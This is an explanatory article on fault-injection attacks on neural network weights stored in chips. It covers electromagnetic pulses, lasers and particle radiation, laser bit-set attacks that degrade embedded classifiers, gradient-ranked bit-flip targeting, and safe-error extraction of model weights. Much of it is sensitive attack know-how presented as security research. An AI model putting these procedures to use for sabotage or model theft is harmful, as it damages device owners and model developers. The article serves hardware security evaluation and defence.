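# How electromagnetic pulses, lasers and heavy-ion radiation corrupt neural network weights

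## How a physical disturbance changes a stored number

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies its inputs by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs, and afterward the weights normally stay fixed. Their values hold most of what the network has learned. A modest-sized image classifier has about ten million weights, and a large language model has many billions.

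A network's weights are stored in a memory chip as bits, each held as a physical state such as an electric charge. A magnetic pulse, a focused flash of light or a fast charged particle can alter that state while no program is writing to the memory. Engineers first encountered the problem in orbit. In 1975, Binder, Smith and Holman of the Hughes Corporation traced anomalies in a communications satellite to cosmic rays triggering its digital circuits, as Reed, Kinnison and colleagues (2003) recount in *Single-Event Effects Ground Testing and On-Orbit Rate Prediction Methods*. Security researchers later began causing such errors on purpose, which is called fault injection. *SoK*, an introduction to the field by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports that a theoretical paper of 1997 showed that hardware faults could break encryption, and that the first laser attack, in 2002, needed only a $30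 second-hand camera flash and an $8 laser pointer.

Neural networks became a target once they moved onto small devices that an attacker can pick up and open. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) cites simulations by Hong and colleagues in which flipping one well-chosen bit, from 0 to 1 or the reverse, reduced an image classifier's accuracy by more than 90%. Flipping most other bits does far less damage. The damage depends on which bit the disturbance reaches and how long the wrong value lasts.

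### Where a weight sits and how it reaches the multiplier

Microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside devices such as thermostats and toys, typically store a network's weights in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Each flash cell traps charge on an insulated part of a transistor, and this charge shifts the voltage at which the transistor conducts.

Static random-access memory (SRAM) holds a bit in two inverters wired in a ring. An inverter outputs the opposite of its input, so each one keeps the other's output fixed while the power is on. SRAM is fast but bulky, and chip designers use it for caches and the working buffers of AI accelerators. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. It is much denser than SRAM because each bit needs only that capacitor and one transistor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times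 a second. Phones and servers usually run large models from DRAM.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user defines after manufacture. Its configuration memory, often SRAM, determines which wires connect and what each logic block computes. A wrong bit there can rewire the circuit that does the multiplying, even though every stored weight is still correct.

In analog memory, a cell stores a weight as a conductance, the ease with which it passes current. The circuit applies the input as a voltage, and the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the memory performs both the multiplication and the sum. A cell may have no single bit to flip, and a disturbance shifts its conductance by a small or large amount.

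A digital chip has to move a weight from memory to its arithmetic unit before using it. On a microcontroller, a load instruction places an address on a bus (a bundle of parallel wires), and the flash memory reads the cells at that address and puts their bits on a second bus. A register next to the arithmetic unit copies those bits when the clock ticks, and the multiplier then reads the register. In a larger machine, the weight is copied from a drive into DRAM when the model loads, then into on-chip SRAM, then into a register. If a pulse corrupts the copy in DRAM, every later calculation with that weight uses the wrong number, but if it corrupts only the bits on the bus, the error affects one use and the next load fetches the right value.

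### A changing magnetic field

Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) uses a small coil held about a millimetre from the chip. A generator drives a short burst of current through the coil, and the magnetic field around it rises and collapses within nanoseconds. Faraday's law gives the voltage that this change induces in any closed loop of wire nearby:

$$\mathcal{E} = -\frac{d\Phi_B}{dt}, \qquad \Phi_B = \int \vec{B}\cdot d\vec{A}$$

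Here Φ_B is the magnetic flux, the field B summed over the area of the loop. The voltage depends on how fast the flux changes, so a steady field induces none, however strong it is. Suppose the field through a loop of one square millimetre rises by a hundredth of a tesla, roughly the strength of a refrigerator magnet. If the rise takes two nanoseconds, it induces 5 volts, more than most chips run on. If it takes two milliseconds, it induces 5 millionths of a volt.

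An electromagnetic pulse disturbs a chip mostly through the loops in its power supply wiring. Dumont, Lisart and Maurine (2019), in *Electromagnetic Fault Injection*, point out that the supply and ground wires form a mesh full of closed loops, whereas the wires that carry logic signals do not form loops. In their model, the pulse makes the supply and ground voltages bounce, and the difference between them, which powers the transistors, can turn negative for a few nanoseconds.

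How that dip becomes a wrong bit is less settled. One explanation is that the weakened supply slows the logic, so a signal arrives late and the register copies an old value. Another is that the dip disturbs the register itself as it copies. Dumont and colleagues favour the second. They varied the timing of the pulse within the clock cycle at 30, 50 and 70 MHz and found a vulnerable window of between 6 and 7.1 nanoseconds around the rising clock edge at each speed. Late signals should become more common at higher clock speeds, because signals have less time to arrive, so a window of nearly constant width fits the second explanation better. *EM Injection* also cites a detector built to catch late signals that worked only partially against electromagnetic pulses, which weighs against the first explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude from other experiments that both effects may occur in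 the same attack.

In *Electromagnetic fault injection*, Moro, Dehbaoui and colleagues (2013) recorded what such a pulse does to a number being read from flash memory. They pulsed a 32-bit microcontroller as it loaded the hexadecimal value 12345678, in which each digit stands for four bits, into a register. They repeated the load 10,000 times with every setting fixed. The correct value arrived in 60.1% of the runs, FFF45679 in 27.4% and FFFC5679 in 12.3%, with two other values making up the rest. The same pulse at the same place therefore produces different values from run to run, but only a few different ones.

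A 172-volt pulse had no effect. At 174 volts the most common result, in 73% of runs, was 92345678, in which only the top bit had changed. As the voltage rose, more bits turned to 1, and from 186 volts upward the register received 32 ones every time. Moro and his colleagues never saw a 1 turn into a 0 in these loads. A fault that can only turn a bit into 1, and so leaves an existing 1 unchanged, is called a bit-set. Lasers aimed at flash memory also produce bit-sets.

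The team's hypothesis, which fits its results, is that the fault occurs because flash responds slowly, so its data reach the bus near the end of the clock cycle. A pulse at that moment would leave the register with a value closer to the bus's resting state between transfers, apparently all ones on this chip. Loads from SRAM, whose data arrive early in the cycle, never showed the fault. The team does not claim that this timing is the only cause. On a chip with a different resting value, the errors would presumably go in a different direction. In all these runs, the number stored in flash stayed correct and only the copy in transit was wrong.

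A pulse can also change the data held in memory. Liu, Guo and Tang (2023), in *Fault Model Analysis of DRAM under Electromagnetic Fault Injection Attack*, scanned a probe over five memory chips. The number of errors divided by the number of pulses was 0.28% and 0.48% for the two DRAM chips, 0.08% for a flash chip, 0.05% for an SRAM chip and zero for an EEPROM (an older relative of flash). With one or two chips of each kind, this ranking is only tentative. On the newer DRAM chip, every fault covered several bytes, some covered more than 4,096, and most lasted until the program wrote to the address again.

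Many of these errors last because of how DRAM reads a cell. Reading connects the cell's tiny capacitor to a wire, which had ten times its capacitance in the simulated circuit. This drains the cell and changes the wire's voltage only slightly. An amplifier then converts that change into a 1 or a 0, and the chip writes the result back into the cell. In the simulation, a disturbance of about 2 volts on the ground line early in a read made the amplifier produce the wrong bit, which was then written back into the cell. When the disturbance came during the write-back stage at the end of the read, the wire returned the cell to its correct voltage and the error did not last.

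At some probe positions, reads of one address kept returning the contents of another, a fixed distance away, although no bit had flipped in the usual sense. The team suspects a fault in the circuit that decodes addresses. In a neural network, this would put a plausible weight in the wrong place, and no check on the weight's size could catch the error.

### Stray interference and deliberate pulses

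Electronic devices routinely operate near motors, radio transmitters and switching power supplies, all of which produce changing fields. These fields would enter a circuit by the same route as a deliberate electromagnetic pulse. *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks* (2014) lists the power distribution network's rails among the main risk factors for electromagnetic interference in a circuit.

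The evidence, however, covers only deliberate pulses. Experimenters have measured wrong values in flash, SRAM and DRAM under a coil. There appears to be no comparable measurement of a network's weights changing under stray interference, and there are physical reasons to expect the effect to be rare. Moro and colleagues had to search a square three millimetres wide for the few probe positions that worked, and there, lowering the voltage from 174 to 172 made the fault disappear. They also timed the pulse to a single clock cycle. A stray field would have to match all of this by chance and from much farther away, and the field of a small coil falls roughly with the cube of the distance. The effect is still possible, but restarting the device erases a corrupted weight in DRAM, along with any chance of finding the cause.

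The pulse from a lightning strike or a nuclear explosion follows the same law, but it covers a wide area, enters mainly through long cables and can burn out components. The coil experiments therefore provide little evidence about its effects.

Accidental upsets from natural particles, by contrast, have been documented for decades. The 1975 satellite study counted four in 17 years of operation. In 1979 May and Woods found that traces of uranium and thorium in a chip's packaging emitted enough radiation to flip bits. Liu, Wang and colleagues also mention an electronic voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes, which they attribute to a cosmic ray. A single flipped bit could add exactly that many votes, because 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12.

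### Light

Laser fault injection relies on the photoelectric effect inside silicon. A photon with enough energy knocks an electron loose, leaving a "hole" that moves through the crystal like a positive charge. In most of the chip, the electron and hole soon recombine without effect. But at certain junctions inside a transistor that is switched off, a strong electric field pulls them apart, producing a brief current that may outlast the flash of light by a few hundred picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

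In an SRAM cell, the current produced by the light can be enough to flip the stored bit. It lowers the voltage at the output of one inverter. The second inverter takes this lowered voltage as its input and switches, and its output feeds back to the first, so the pair settles in the opposite state. When the light goes out, the cell is stable again and holds the wrong bit.

*Laser-Induced Faults in SRAM Memory Cells* (Dutertre, Roscian and colleagues, 2013) shows that the laser-sensitive spot in a memory cell depends on the stored bit, because the bit determines which transistors are off. At one spot the beam only changes a 0 to a 1, and at another spot in the same cell it only changes a 1 to a 0. The light also draws current from the local supply wires and lowers their voltage, which adds to the disturbance.

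*An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) used near-infrared light with a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres. Photons at this wavelength carry about 1.17 electronvolts, just above the roughly 1.12 needed to free an electron in silicon. Light so close to this limit passes through a good thickness of silicon before being absorbed, so the experimenters could open the chip from behind and aim the laser at the transistors without the metal wiring in the way.

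*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a security study of a processor design, says the laser is widely considered the most practical tool for precise and repeatable bit flips. An electromagnetic pulse is less precise. In Moro's experiment, a pulse at 174 volts changed exactly one bit, but the chip determined which one. The coil that produces the pulse works through an intact chip package and usually costs less than a laser. Liu, Wang and colleagues put the price of equipment for electromagnetic fault injection at $4,000 to more than $10,000, and that of professional laser benches at over $50,000.

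### Charged particles

In this field, a heavy ion is any atomic nucleus heavier than hydrogen's. Much like the laser, it frees electrons along its path through silicon and leaves a track of charge. Nearby junctions collect part of that charge. If a memory cell collects more than a threshold amount, called its critical charge, the bit flips. Otherwise, the cell recovers. When one particle changes the state of one or more cells, the event is called a single-event upset (SEU).

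The amount of charge depends on the ion's linear energy transfer (LET), the energy it deposits per unit of path divided by the density of the material:

$$\text{LET} = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{dE}{dx}$$

LET is usually given in MeV·cm²/mg. *Radiation Hardness Assurance Testing of Microelectronic Devices and Integrated Circuits* (Schwank, Shaneyfelt and Dodd, Sandia National Laboratories, 2008) states that a LET of 97 leaves one picocoulomb of charge per micrometre of silicon. A LET of 1 therefore leaves about 10 femtocoulombs (fC, thousandths of a picocoulomb) per micrometre. The energy deposited also leads to this figure, since an ion with a LET of 1 deposits about 233 keV per micrometre of silicon, which corresponds to about 10 fC at the 22.5 keV per femtocoulomb used in *Soft Error Rate in Space* (2025).

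Very little charge can flip a modern memory cell. For one SRAM design, *Heavy Ion Induced SEU Sensitivity Evaluation of 3D Integrated SRAMs* (2016) calculated critical charges of 1.5 fC and 4.2 fC for the cell's two types of transistor. The smaller value is about 9,400 electrons. If the cell collects charge from one micrometre of the ion's track, a LET of about 0.15 is enough to flip it. A xenon ion with a LET of 60, common in test beams, leaves about 400 times that critical charge over the same distance.

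Excess charge spreads to neighbouring memory cells. Coronetti, García-Alía and colleagues (2024), in *SRAM-based heavy ion beam flux and LET dosimetry*, exposed a commercial 16-megabit SRAM to beams at five European facilities and found single ions that flipped as many as 50 bits. Manufacturers assign physically adjacent cells to different data words, so such a cluster flips one bit in each of many words, which error-correcting codes can repair. Without error correction, one ion could alter dozens of weights.

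Beam tests express a chip's sensitivity as a cross-section. The experimenter counts the upsets N and divides by the fluence Φ, the number of particles that have passed through each square centimetre. For a memory it is common to divide by the number of bits n as well:

$$\sigma = \frac{N}{\Phi}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{bit}} = \frac{N}{\Phi\, n}$$

The cross-section is the number of upsets divided by the number of ions delivered per square centimetre, so it is an area. If a beam delivers a million ions per square centimetre and the tester counts 500 upsets, the cross-section is 0.0005 cm², as if the chip carried a target of that size and every ion that hit it caused one upset. The cross-section is zero up to a threshold LET, then climbs and usually levels off as LET increases.

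That final value can be much larger than the physical size of the vulnerable part, although Reed and colleagues describe equating the two as the traditional assumption. For the SRAM that Coronetti's team measured, the fitted curve levels off at 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ cm² per bit, or 26 square micrometres, but each bit occupies less than one square micrometre of the chip. The value is so large because every flipped bit in a cluster was counted separately. When the team counted each cluster as one event, about 86% of the ions that crossed the active area caused an event, at any LET above 10. A published cross-section is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted as an event.

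Protons and neutrons usually flip cells indirectly. A neutron has no charge, and a proton generally deposits too little energy to flip a cell on its own. Roughly one proton in ten thousand to one in a million strikes a silicon nucleus hard enough to cause a nuclear reaction, and the fragments behave like short-range heavy ions. Proton cross-sections are therefore small, and testers plot them against proton energy instead of LET.

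### How long the error lasts

A transient fault affects only the value that the chip is reading or computing at that moment. The stored weight is intact, so the next read returns it correctly, but the network may still give a wrong answer for the input it was processing. The wrong values that Moro reported on the flash bus are transient faults.

A persistent fault leaves the wrong value in memory until something overwrites it, and every inference until then uses the bad weight. The flipped SRAM cell is an example, as are most of the DRAM faults that Liu, Guo and Tang found. Reloading the model corrects the weight if the copy being loaded is intact. If the error is in the flash memory from which the device loads its weights, a restart copies the error again.

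Physical damage changes the memory cell itself, so rewriting the stored value may not restore the cell's behaviour. Radiation can cause this damage suddenly. In a latch-up, an unintended path through the silicon starts to conduct and carries a heavy current until someone cuts the power, and the current may destroy the part before then. In a gate rupture, an ion breaks through a transistor's insulating layer. Damage can also build up slowly, as trapped charge alters the transistors. Reed and his colleagues warn that this happens during proton tests, so the chip has changed slightly by the end of a run.

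A single-event functional interrupt (SEFI) makes the device hang until someone resets it. Silent data corruption is a wrong result without an error message. A corrupted weight can easily cause this because the network keeps running and produces an answer in the usual form.

### What one bit does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on what the bit stands for. In the 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, a weight consists of one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a number e, and 23 fraction bits m. Its value, in the notation of Breier and colleagues, is

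$$v = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1.m)$$

The weight 0.5 has a sign bit of 0, exponent bits 01111110 (126) and a fraction of zero, which together represent 2⁻¹. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent bits to 11111110 (254) and the weight to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight by only about 0.00000006.

The example is fairly typical, because trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, and any FP32 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. A bit-set fault in that position is therefore enough to cause the damage. For nearly all weights between −1 and 1, the flip multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, so 0.01 becomes 3.4 × 10³⁶. For a weight with magnitude between 1 and 2, the flip fills the exponent with ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an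 undefined calculation).

Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory. Engineers choose a scale factor S when they convert the model, and in the simplest case the real weight is S × q, where q is the stored integer. q ranges from −128 to 127, and its top bit, the sign bit, counts as −128. For example, the stored integer 35 is 00100011 in binary, or 32 + 2 + 1. Flipping the sign bit gives 10100011, which is 35 − 128 = −93. A single bit flip can change q by at most 128, so it can change the weight by at most 128 × S. Four-bit integers (INT4) follow the same pattern with a smaller limit, and the 16-bit floating-point format (FP16) behaves like larger floating-point formats but over a smaller range.

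| Format | Weight before | Bit that changes from 0 to 1 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.5 | highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 0.5 | highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| INT8 | 35 | sign bit | −93 |
| INT4 | 3 | sign bit | −5 |

The values that Moro's team recorded show that the damage from a fault depends on the number format. If the word 12345678 had held four INT8 weights, the fault at 174 volts would have changed the first from 18 to −110. If it had held a single FP32 weight, the fault would have changed a positive number very close to zero into a negative one very close to zero, which hardly matters. The thirty-two ones recorded at 186 volts would do more harm in FP32, where they are a NaN, than in INT8, where they are four quite harmless weights of −1.

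Particles strike at random, so the cross-section is used to estimate how many bits they will flip. For example, four million weights might be stored in a memory with a cross-section of 10⁻⁸ cm² per bit and exposed to 100 ions per square centimetre. In INT8, the weights fill 32 million bits, of which about 32 flip, including about four sign bits. FP32 uses four times as many bits, so about 128 flip, including about four that are the highest exponent bit of a weight. The expected number of worst-case flips is therefore the same in both formats, but their severity differs.

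A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. With inputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 and weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, the sum is 0.40 − 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.40. The FP32 flip changes the weight of 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, so the first product becomes about 1.4 × 10³⁸. FP32 keeps only about seven significant digits, so the other two products are lost to rounding and the neuron no longer responds to those inputs. Each neuron in the next layer that receives this output multiplies it by its own weight, which gives another huge number with the sign of that weight. If the first input were 2 or more, the product would exceed the largest FP32 number and become infinity. Adding two infinities of opposite sign gives NaN, and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN.

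A corrupted weight does not always change the network's output. If the input to that weight is zero, so is the product. Many networks also replace negative sums with zero before passing them on, so a huge negative value only sets one neuron's output to zero for that input. The same corrupted weight can therefore cause a wrong answer for one photograph without affecting the answer for the next.

If an INT8 weight of 35 with a scale factor of 0.01 replaces the neuron's 0.5, it represents 0.35, and the correct sum is 0.28. Setting the sign bit changes the weight to −0.93 and the sum to about −0.74. The other inputs still count, and in a neuron with several hundred of them, the error may not change the final answer. When Breier and colleagues aimed real pulses at a memory chip, they also found that integer weights generally kept far more of their accuracy than floating-point ones.

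## A laser aimed at a microcontroller's flash memory

The flash memory in a microcontroller is usually NOR flash, which lets the processor read any word directly. Colombier, Menu and colleagues showed in *Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (2018) that a laser can change single bits of a word while a 32-bit microcontroller reads it, without changing the value stored in the flash. They used this effect to corrupt program instructions, and some of them later aimed the laser at weights.

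### Why the laser only turns 0 into 1

To read a flash cell, the chip applies a fixed voltage and compares the current through the cell's transistor with a reference current. Electrons trapped on the transistor's floating gate, which is insulated, weaken the current. A charged cell's current therefore stays below the reference and the cell reads as 0, while an empty cell's current exceeds it and the cell reads as 1 (Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues, 2024, *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks*).

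A laser pulse during the read frees electrons and holes in the transistors under the spot. The voltage that the chip has applied for the read drives them to ground as an extra current, on the same wire as the cell's own current. The chip then compares the sum of the two with the reference:

$$\text{bit read} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } I_{\text{cell}} + I_{\text{light}} > I_{\text{ref}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

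The extra current can raise a 0 above the reference but cannot pull a 1 below it, so the laser only turns 0s into 1s, which is called a bit-set fault. The trapped electrons stay where they are, so the next read without the laser returns the right value. If a manufacturer used a charged cell to represent 1, the laser would turn 1s into 0s instead.

Moro's electromagnetic pulses also set bits in words read from flash, but his team hypothesizes that the fault occurs during the transfer over the bus, not during the comparison inside the memory.

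*An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* reports a direct test of whether the laser changes bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The experimenters moved a laser across the flash in steps of 5 micrometres while the chip read either a word of 32 zeros or a word of 32 ones. Each bit of the all-zeros word changed to 1 in turn, and no laser position changed a 1 to a 0. With two laser spots, the team set two chosen bits of the same word to 1 at once.

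### Why one position hits every fourth weight

Flash memory is a grid in which horizontal wires select a row of cells and vertical wires, called bit lines, carry the cells' currents to the comparison circuits. Grandamme's team mapped the 128-kilobyte flash of a common microcontroller, which has 512 rows and 2,048 bit lines. The bit lines form 32 groups of 64, one group for each bit of a 32-bit word. The first group holds bit 31 of every word, the next holds bit 30, and so on down to bit 0.

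When the processor reads a word, the chip connects one bit line from each group. Light falling on any cell along a connected line adds current to that line, whichever row the chip is reading. Which bit the laser sets therefore depends on its position across the groups and hardly at all on its position along the bit lines. In the scan for *An Overview of Laser Injection*, moving the spot along the bit lines did not alter which bit changed.

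This layout also explains how a wide beam can set a single bit. A cell is about 0.7 micrometres wide, so a 15-micrometre spot covers about twenty bit lines. But these can all fall within one group, which is about 44 micrometres wide, and the chip reads only one line from each group at a time. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* (2020) reports that a spot more than 20 micrometres across caused single-bit faults in flash from two manufacturers.

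A 32-bit word holds four INT8 weights. On the chips in these experiments, bits 0 to 7 belong to the first weight, bits 8 to 15 to the second, and so on. A laser aimed at the group for bit 7 can therefore set the sign bit of the first, fifth and ninth weights in the memory, and of every fourth weight after that. The attacker has to move the beam or add a second one to reach the weights in between.

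### From one neuron to a digit classifier

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, report what they describe as the first such attack on weights in a microcontroller. Their chip had a Cortex-M3 processor, a common design for small devices, running at 8 MHz. They milled away its package to expose the silicon. They acted as a security evaluator with full knowledge of the network, and changed the network's program to send the laser an electrical signal when the processor was about to load a weight.

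They began with a single neuron whose four INT8 weights filled one 32-bit word. As they moved the laser along the flash, it set the bits of the four weights one after another. They repeated the scan with other weight values, and the laser always set the same bit at a given position.

The next network classified irises into three species from four measurements of each flower. It had four hidden neurons and classified 96% of the test flowers correctly. The team fired the laser each time the microcontroller loaded a weight, and ran 50 test flowers at each laser position. Accuracy fell when the laser hit any of four regions of the flash, one for each weight in a word. Within each region, accuracy fell most at the sign bit, which shifts an INT8 weight the most, and less at each lower bit.

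At the most harmful position, five bit-sets cut accuracy to 30%, about the same as guessing among three species. The average position produced about six bit-sets, so which bits were set mattered more than how many. With a second laser spot, the team could reach half of the weights in one inference instead of a quarter. The number of bit-sets rose to as many as 12, and faults in the lower bits became more harmful.

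The largest network the team attacked with the laser recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The team compressed each image to 50 numbers, which let it use a network of only 620 weights, or 4,960 bits. Without faults, the network was right 92% of the time. The laser again fired at every load, and the largest drop in accuracy was 65.5%, which took 25 bit-sets. At a few positions, accuracy rose very slightly.

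That number fits the layout of the flash, if Dumont's chip resembles the one that Grandamme mapped. The 620 weights fill 155 words. A 15-micrometre spot covers about a third of the bit lines in a group, so it reaches one bit in each of about 50 words. If half of these bits are already 1, the laser can change about 25. The network also occupies nearly every bit line, which explains why the team could still find the sign bits in this scan but could hardly tell the lower bits apart.

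### Choosing which bits to hit

Firing at every weight wastes most of the shots. To find the few that matter, Dumont and colleagues adapted the Bit-Flip Attack, a method that Rakin, He and Fan published in 2019. It works like training in reverse. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The attack looks for altered weights W′ that make the loss as large as possible on a small set of inputs x with correct labels y, while changing at most B bits:

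$$\max_{W'} \sum_{i} L\big(M(x_i; W'),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{HD}(W', W) \le B$$

M is the network, and HD, the Hamming distance, is the number of bits in which the two sets of weights differ. No computer can try all the combinations of bits, so the attack ranks the bits by the gradient of the loss, an estimate of how much the loss would change if a bit changed slightly. An INT8 weight with bits b₀ to b₇ and scale factor S has the value

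$$w = S\,\Big(-128\,b_7 + \sum_{k=0}^{6} 2^k\, b_k\Big)$$

and the chain rule gives the gradient for each of its bits:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_7} = -128\,S\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = 2^k S\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \quad (k \le 6)$$

Of a weight's eight bits, the sign bit has the largest gradient in absolute value. Changing it from 0 to 1 lowers the weight, so the best targets are positive or zero weights for which a lower value raises the loss.

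The gradient is only an estimate, and it is less reliable for a jump as large as 128 steps. The attack therefore flips each of the top-ranked bits in a simulated copy of the network, measures the damage and flips it back. It keeps the most harmful flip, recalculates the gradients and repeats the process. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection*, flipping 13 of 93 million bits in simulation reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%.

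A laser aimed at flash memory can only change bits from 0 to 1, and at any one position it reaches only one bit of one weight in each word. Dumont and colleagues built these limits into their search. For each of the 32 possible positions, their program ranked all the bits and discarded those that were already 1 or that the laser could not reach from there. It then set the highest-ranked remaining bit in the simulated network and repeated the procedure up to 20 times. The team kept the position that gave the lowest accuracy. For the digit network, this was the sign bit of the second weight in each word.

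The researchers moved the real laser to that position and fired it only when the processor loaded one of the 20 chosen weights. They raised the power from 170 to 360 milliwatts so that the light would affect weights at more distant addresses. Five bit-sets, 0.1% of the network's bits, reduced accuracy from 92% to 39%. Ten reduced it to 25%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits, and the other ten did no further damage.

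The simulation predicted almost the same curve. The real laser lowered accuracy slightly more, and the team suggests that its light may also have reached neighbouring cells. Each accuracy comes from 100 inferences, which leaves a sampling error of about five percentage points, so a small gap between the curves could be due to chance. Because the match is close, an evaluator can search for a network's most vulnerable bits on an ordinary computer and use the laser only to confirm them.

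Making the ranking requires a copy of the weights, which many attackers would not have. But in the earlier scans, the laser fired at every load, without the ranking, and still ruined both networks. An attacker without the weights would only need to know where the sign bits are, and could learn that from another chip of the same model.

### Reading weights by trying to change them

A bit-set has no effect on a bit that is already 1, so it can also reveal the bit's original value. The attacker runs the network twice on the same input, setting one bit during the second run, and compares the outputs. Cryptographers call this a safe-error attack and have known since 2000 that it can extract secret keys.

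| Stored bit | Bit the processor receives | Network's output | What the attacker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | changes | the bit is 0 |
| 0 | 1 | stays the same | uncertain |
| 1 | 1 | stays the same | uncertain |

A changed output proves that the bit was 0. An unchanged output may mean that the bit was 1, or that the fault didn't affect the output, for example because the weight's input was zero. If the output stays unchanged across many inputs, the second explanation becomes less likely.

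Dumont and colleagues simulated this attack on a larger digit network with 109,000 weights, using 500 random images. They assumed that setting a sign bit from 0 to 1 would change the output for at least one image, so they treated a bit as 1 if setting it had no visible effect. This recovered 91.9% of the sign bits.

*Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a full method for copying a network. The attacker knows the network's structure but not its weights, and has 8% of its training data. The attacker can also run any input and see the network's score for each category.

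The researchers found that the number of bits revealed depends heavily on the choice of input. The network gives its scores as whole numbers from 0 to 127. When it is confident, one category gets 127 and the rest get 0, and rounding hides the effect of a small change in one weight. When it is undecided, with scores such as 110, 13 and 4, the same change is likely to show. In simulations on the digit network, an input that left the network undecided revealed 8,438 bits on average, compared with 131 for one it classified confidently.

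Random noise left the digit network undecided about 90% of the time. A second network, which sorted small colour photographs into ten categories, put nearly all noise images in the same category with full confidence, so the team used a genetic algorithm to create its inputs. The algorithm started with random images and kept those whose scores came closest to a chosen undecided pattern. It then swapped halves between images, added noise to some and repeated the selection. This method requires only the network's scores. With 150 such inputs, the simulated attack recovered 80% of the photo network's sign bits, and with 1,500 it recovered 90%.

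The team also found a way to infer many of the uncertain bits. If setting a low bit of a weight to 1 changes the output, setting a higher bit should change it too, because the weight moves further. A higher bit that had no effect was therefore probably 1 already. Take the weight 125, which is 01111101 in binary. Suppose the attacker finds that the first bit and the second-to-last bit are 0. Setting the five bits between them had no visible effect, so the attacker infers that they are 1 and now has values for seven of the eight bits. On the photo network, this rule raised the share of recovered bits from 47% to 80%, and fewer than 1% of the inferred bits were wrong.

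Knowing some of a weight's bits limits its range. If the top two bits are both 0, for example, the stored integer lies between 0 and 63. Hector and colleagues trained a copy of the network on their 8% of the data while holding each weight inside its range and pulling it toward the middle. The copy of the photo network reached 75.3% accuracy, against 79.4% for the original, and the two gave the same answer for 85.6% of test images. The team also altered images slightly to fool the copy, and the original classified fewer than 2% of them correctly.

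Those results come from simulation. In a first test with a real laser, the team attacked the 620-weight digit network and recovered 90% of its sign bits with 15 inputs. It again used a signal from the program to time the laser, and the attack took three hours. The time is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of bits and the duration of one inference:

$$T = N_{\text{inputs}} \times N_{\text{bits}} \times t_{\text{inference}} = 15 \times 4{,}960 \times 0.15\ \text{s} \approx 3.1\ \text{hours}$$

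Limiting the attack to the sign bits would have cut it to about 20 minutes. For the larger photo network, with 89,440 weights, the same formula gives about 230 days to test only the sign bits with 1,500 inputs at 0.15 seconds per inference, and a network of that size would probably run more slowly. With 150 inputs, it would still take more than three weeks. The simulated attacks are therefore much less practical than the three-hour experiment suggests.

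Hector and colleagues also tried a defence with little overhead. At each inference they multiplied the outputs of one layer by random factors between 0.9 and 1, so that the scores varied even without a fault. This made the comparison useless and lowered the photo network's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. An attacker could average out the variation, but the team estimated that this would take at least 1,000 inferences per input.

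Other researchers have proposed using different faults to read weights, but they have not done so on a working device either. In *SNIFF*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020) flip the sign of intermediate values. Reversing the sign of one product in a sum shifts the sum by twice that product, so an attacker who can measure the shift and knows the input can calculate the weight exactly. Hector and colleagues note that the method covers only the last layer and assumes that the attacker knows all the others. In *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) simulated a laser on an analog array, where the light adds to the current that represents the result. They inferred the weights with up to 99.7% accuracy.

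### Changes that remain in the flash

In Dumont's and Hector's experiments, the network recovered as soon as the laser stopped. To keep the network failing, an attacker would have to leave the device under the laser and hit the right loads in every inference.

A laser can also change the stored bits themselves. Grandamme and colleagues trace the idea to Skorobogatov, who in 2009 erased bits by heating memory cells with a red laser. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Viera and colleagues hit flash memory with a laser while the chip was writing to it. This turned 1s into 0s, and the errors lasted until the chip was reprogrammed. In *Tampering with the flash memory of microcontrollers* (2023), Dutertre, Pommies and Bertrand made lasting changes from 0 to 1 while the chip was reading the memory. They changed all 32 bits of a stored password to 1 and got past a simple limit on login attempts.

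Grandamme's own team aimed the laser at a chip that was switched off. Without power there is no electric field to separate the electrons and holes that the light frees, so they recombine and produce no current. The light still heats the silicon, and with enough heat, electrons trapped on a floating gate escape. The emptied cell reads as 1 when the power returns. Light cannot put electrons back, so these faults are also bit-sets. The researchers saw no sign of damage to the chips, so these appear to be persistent faults, not physical damage.

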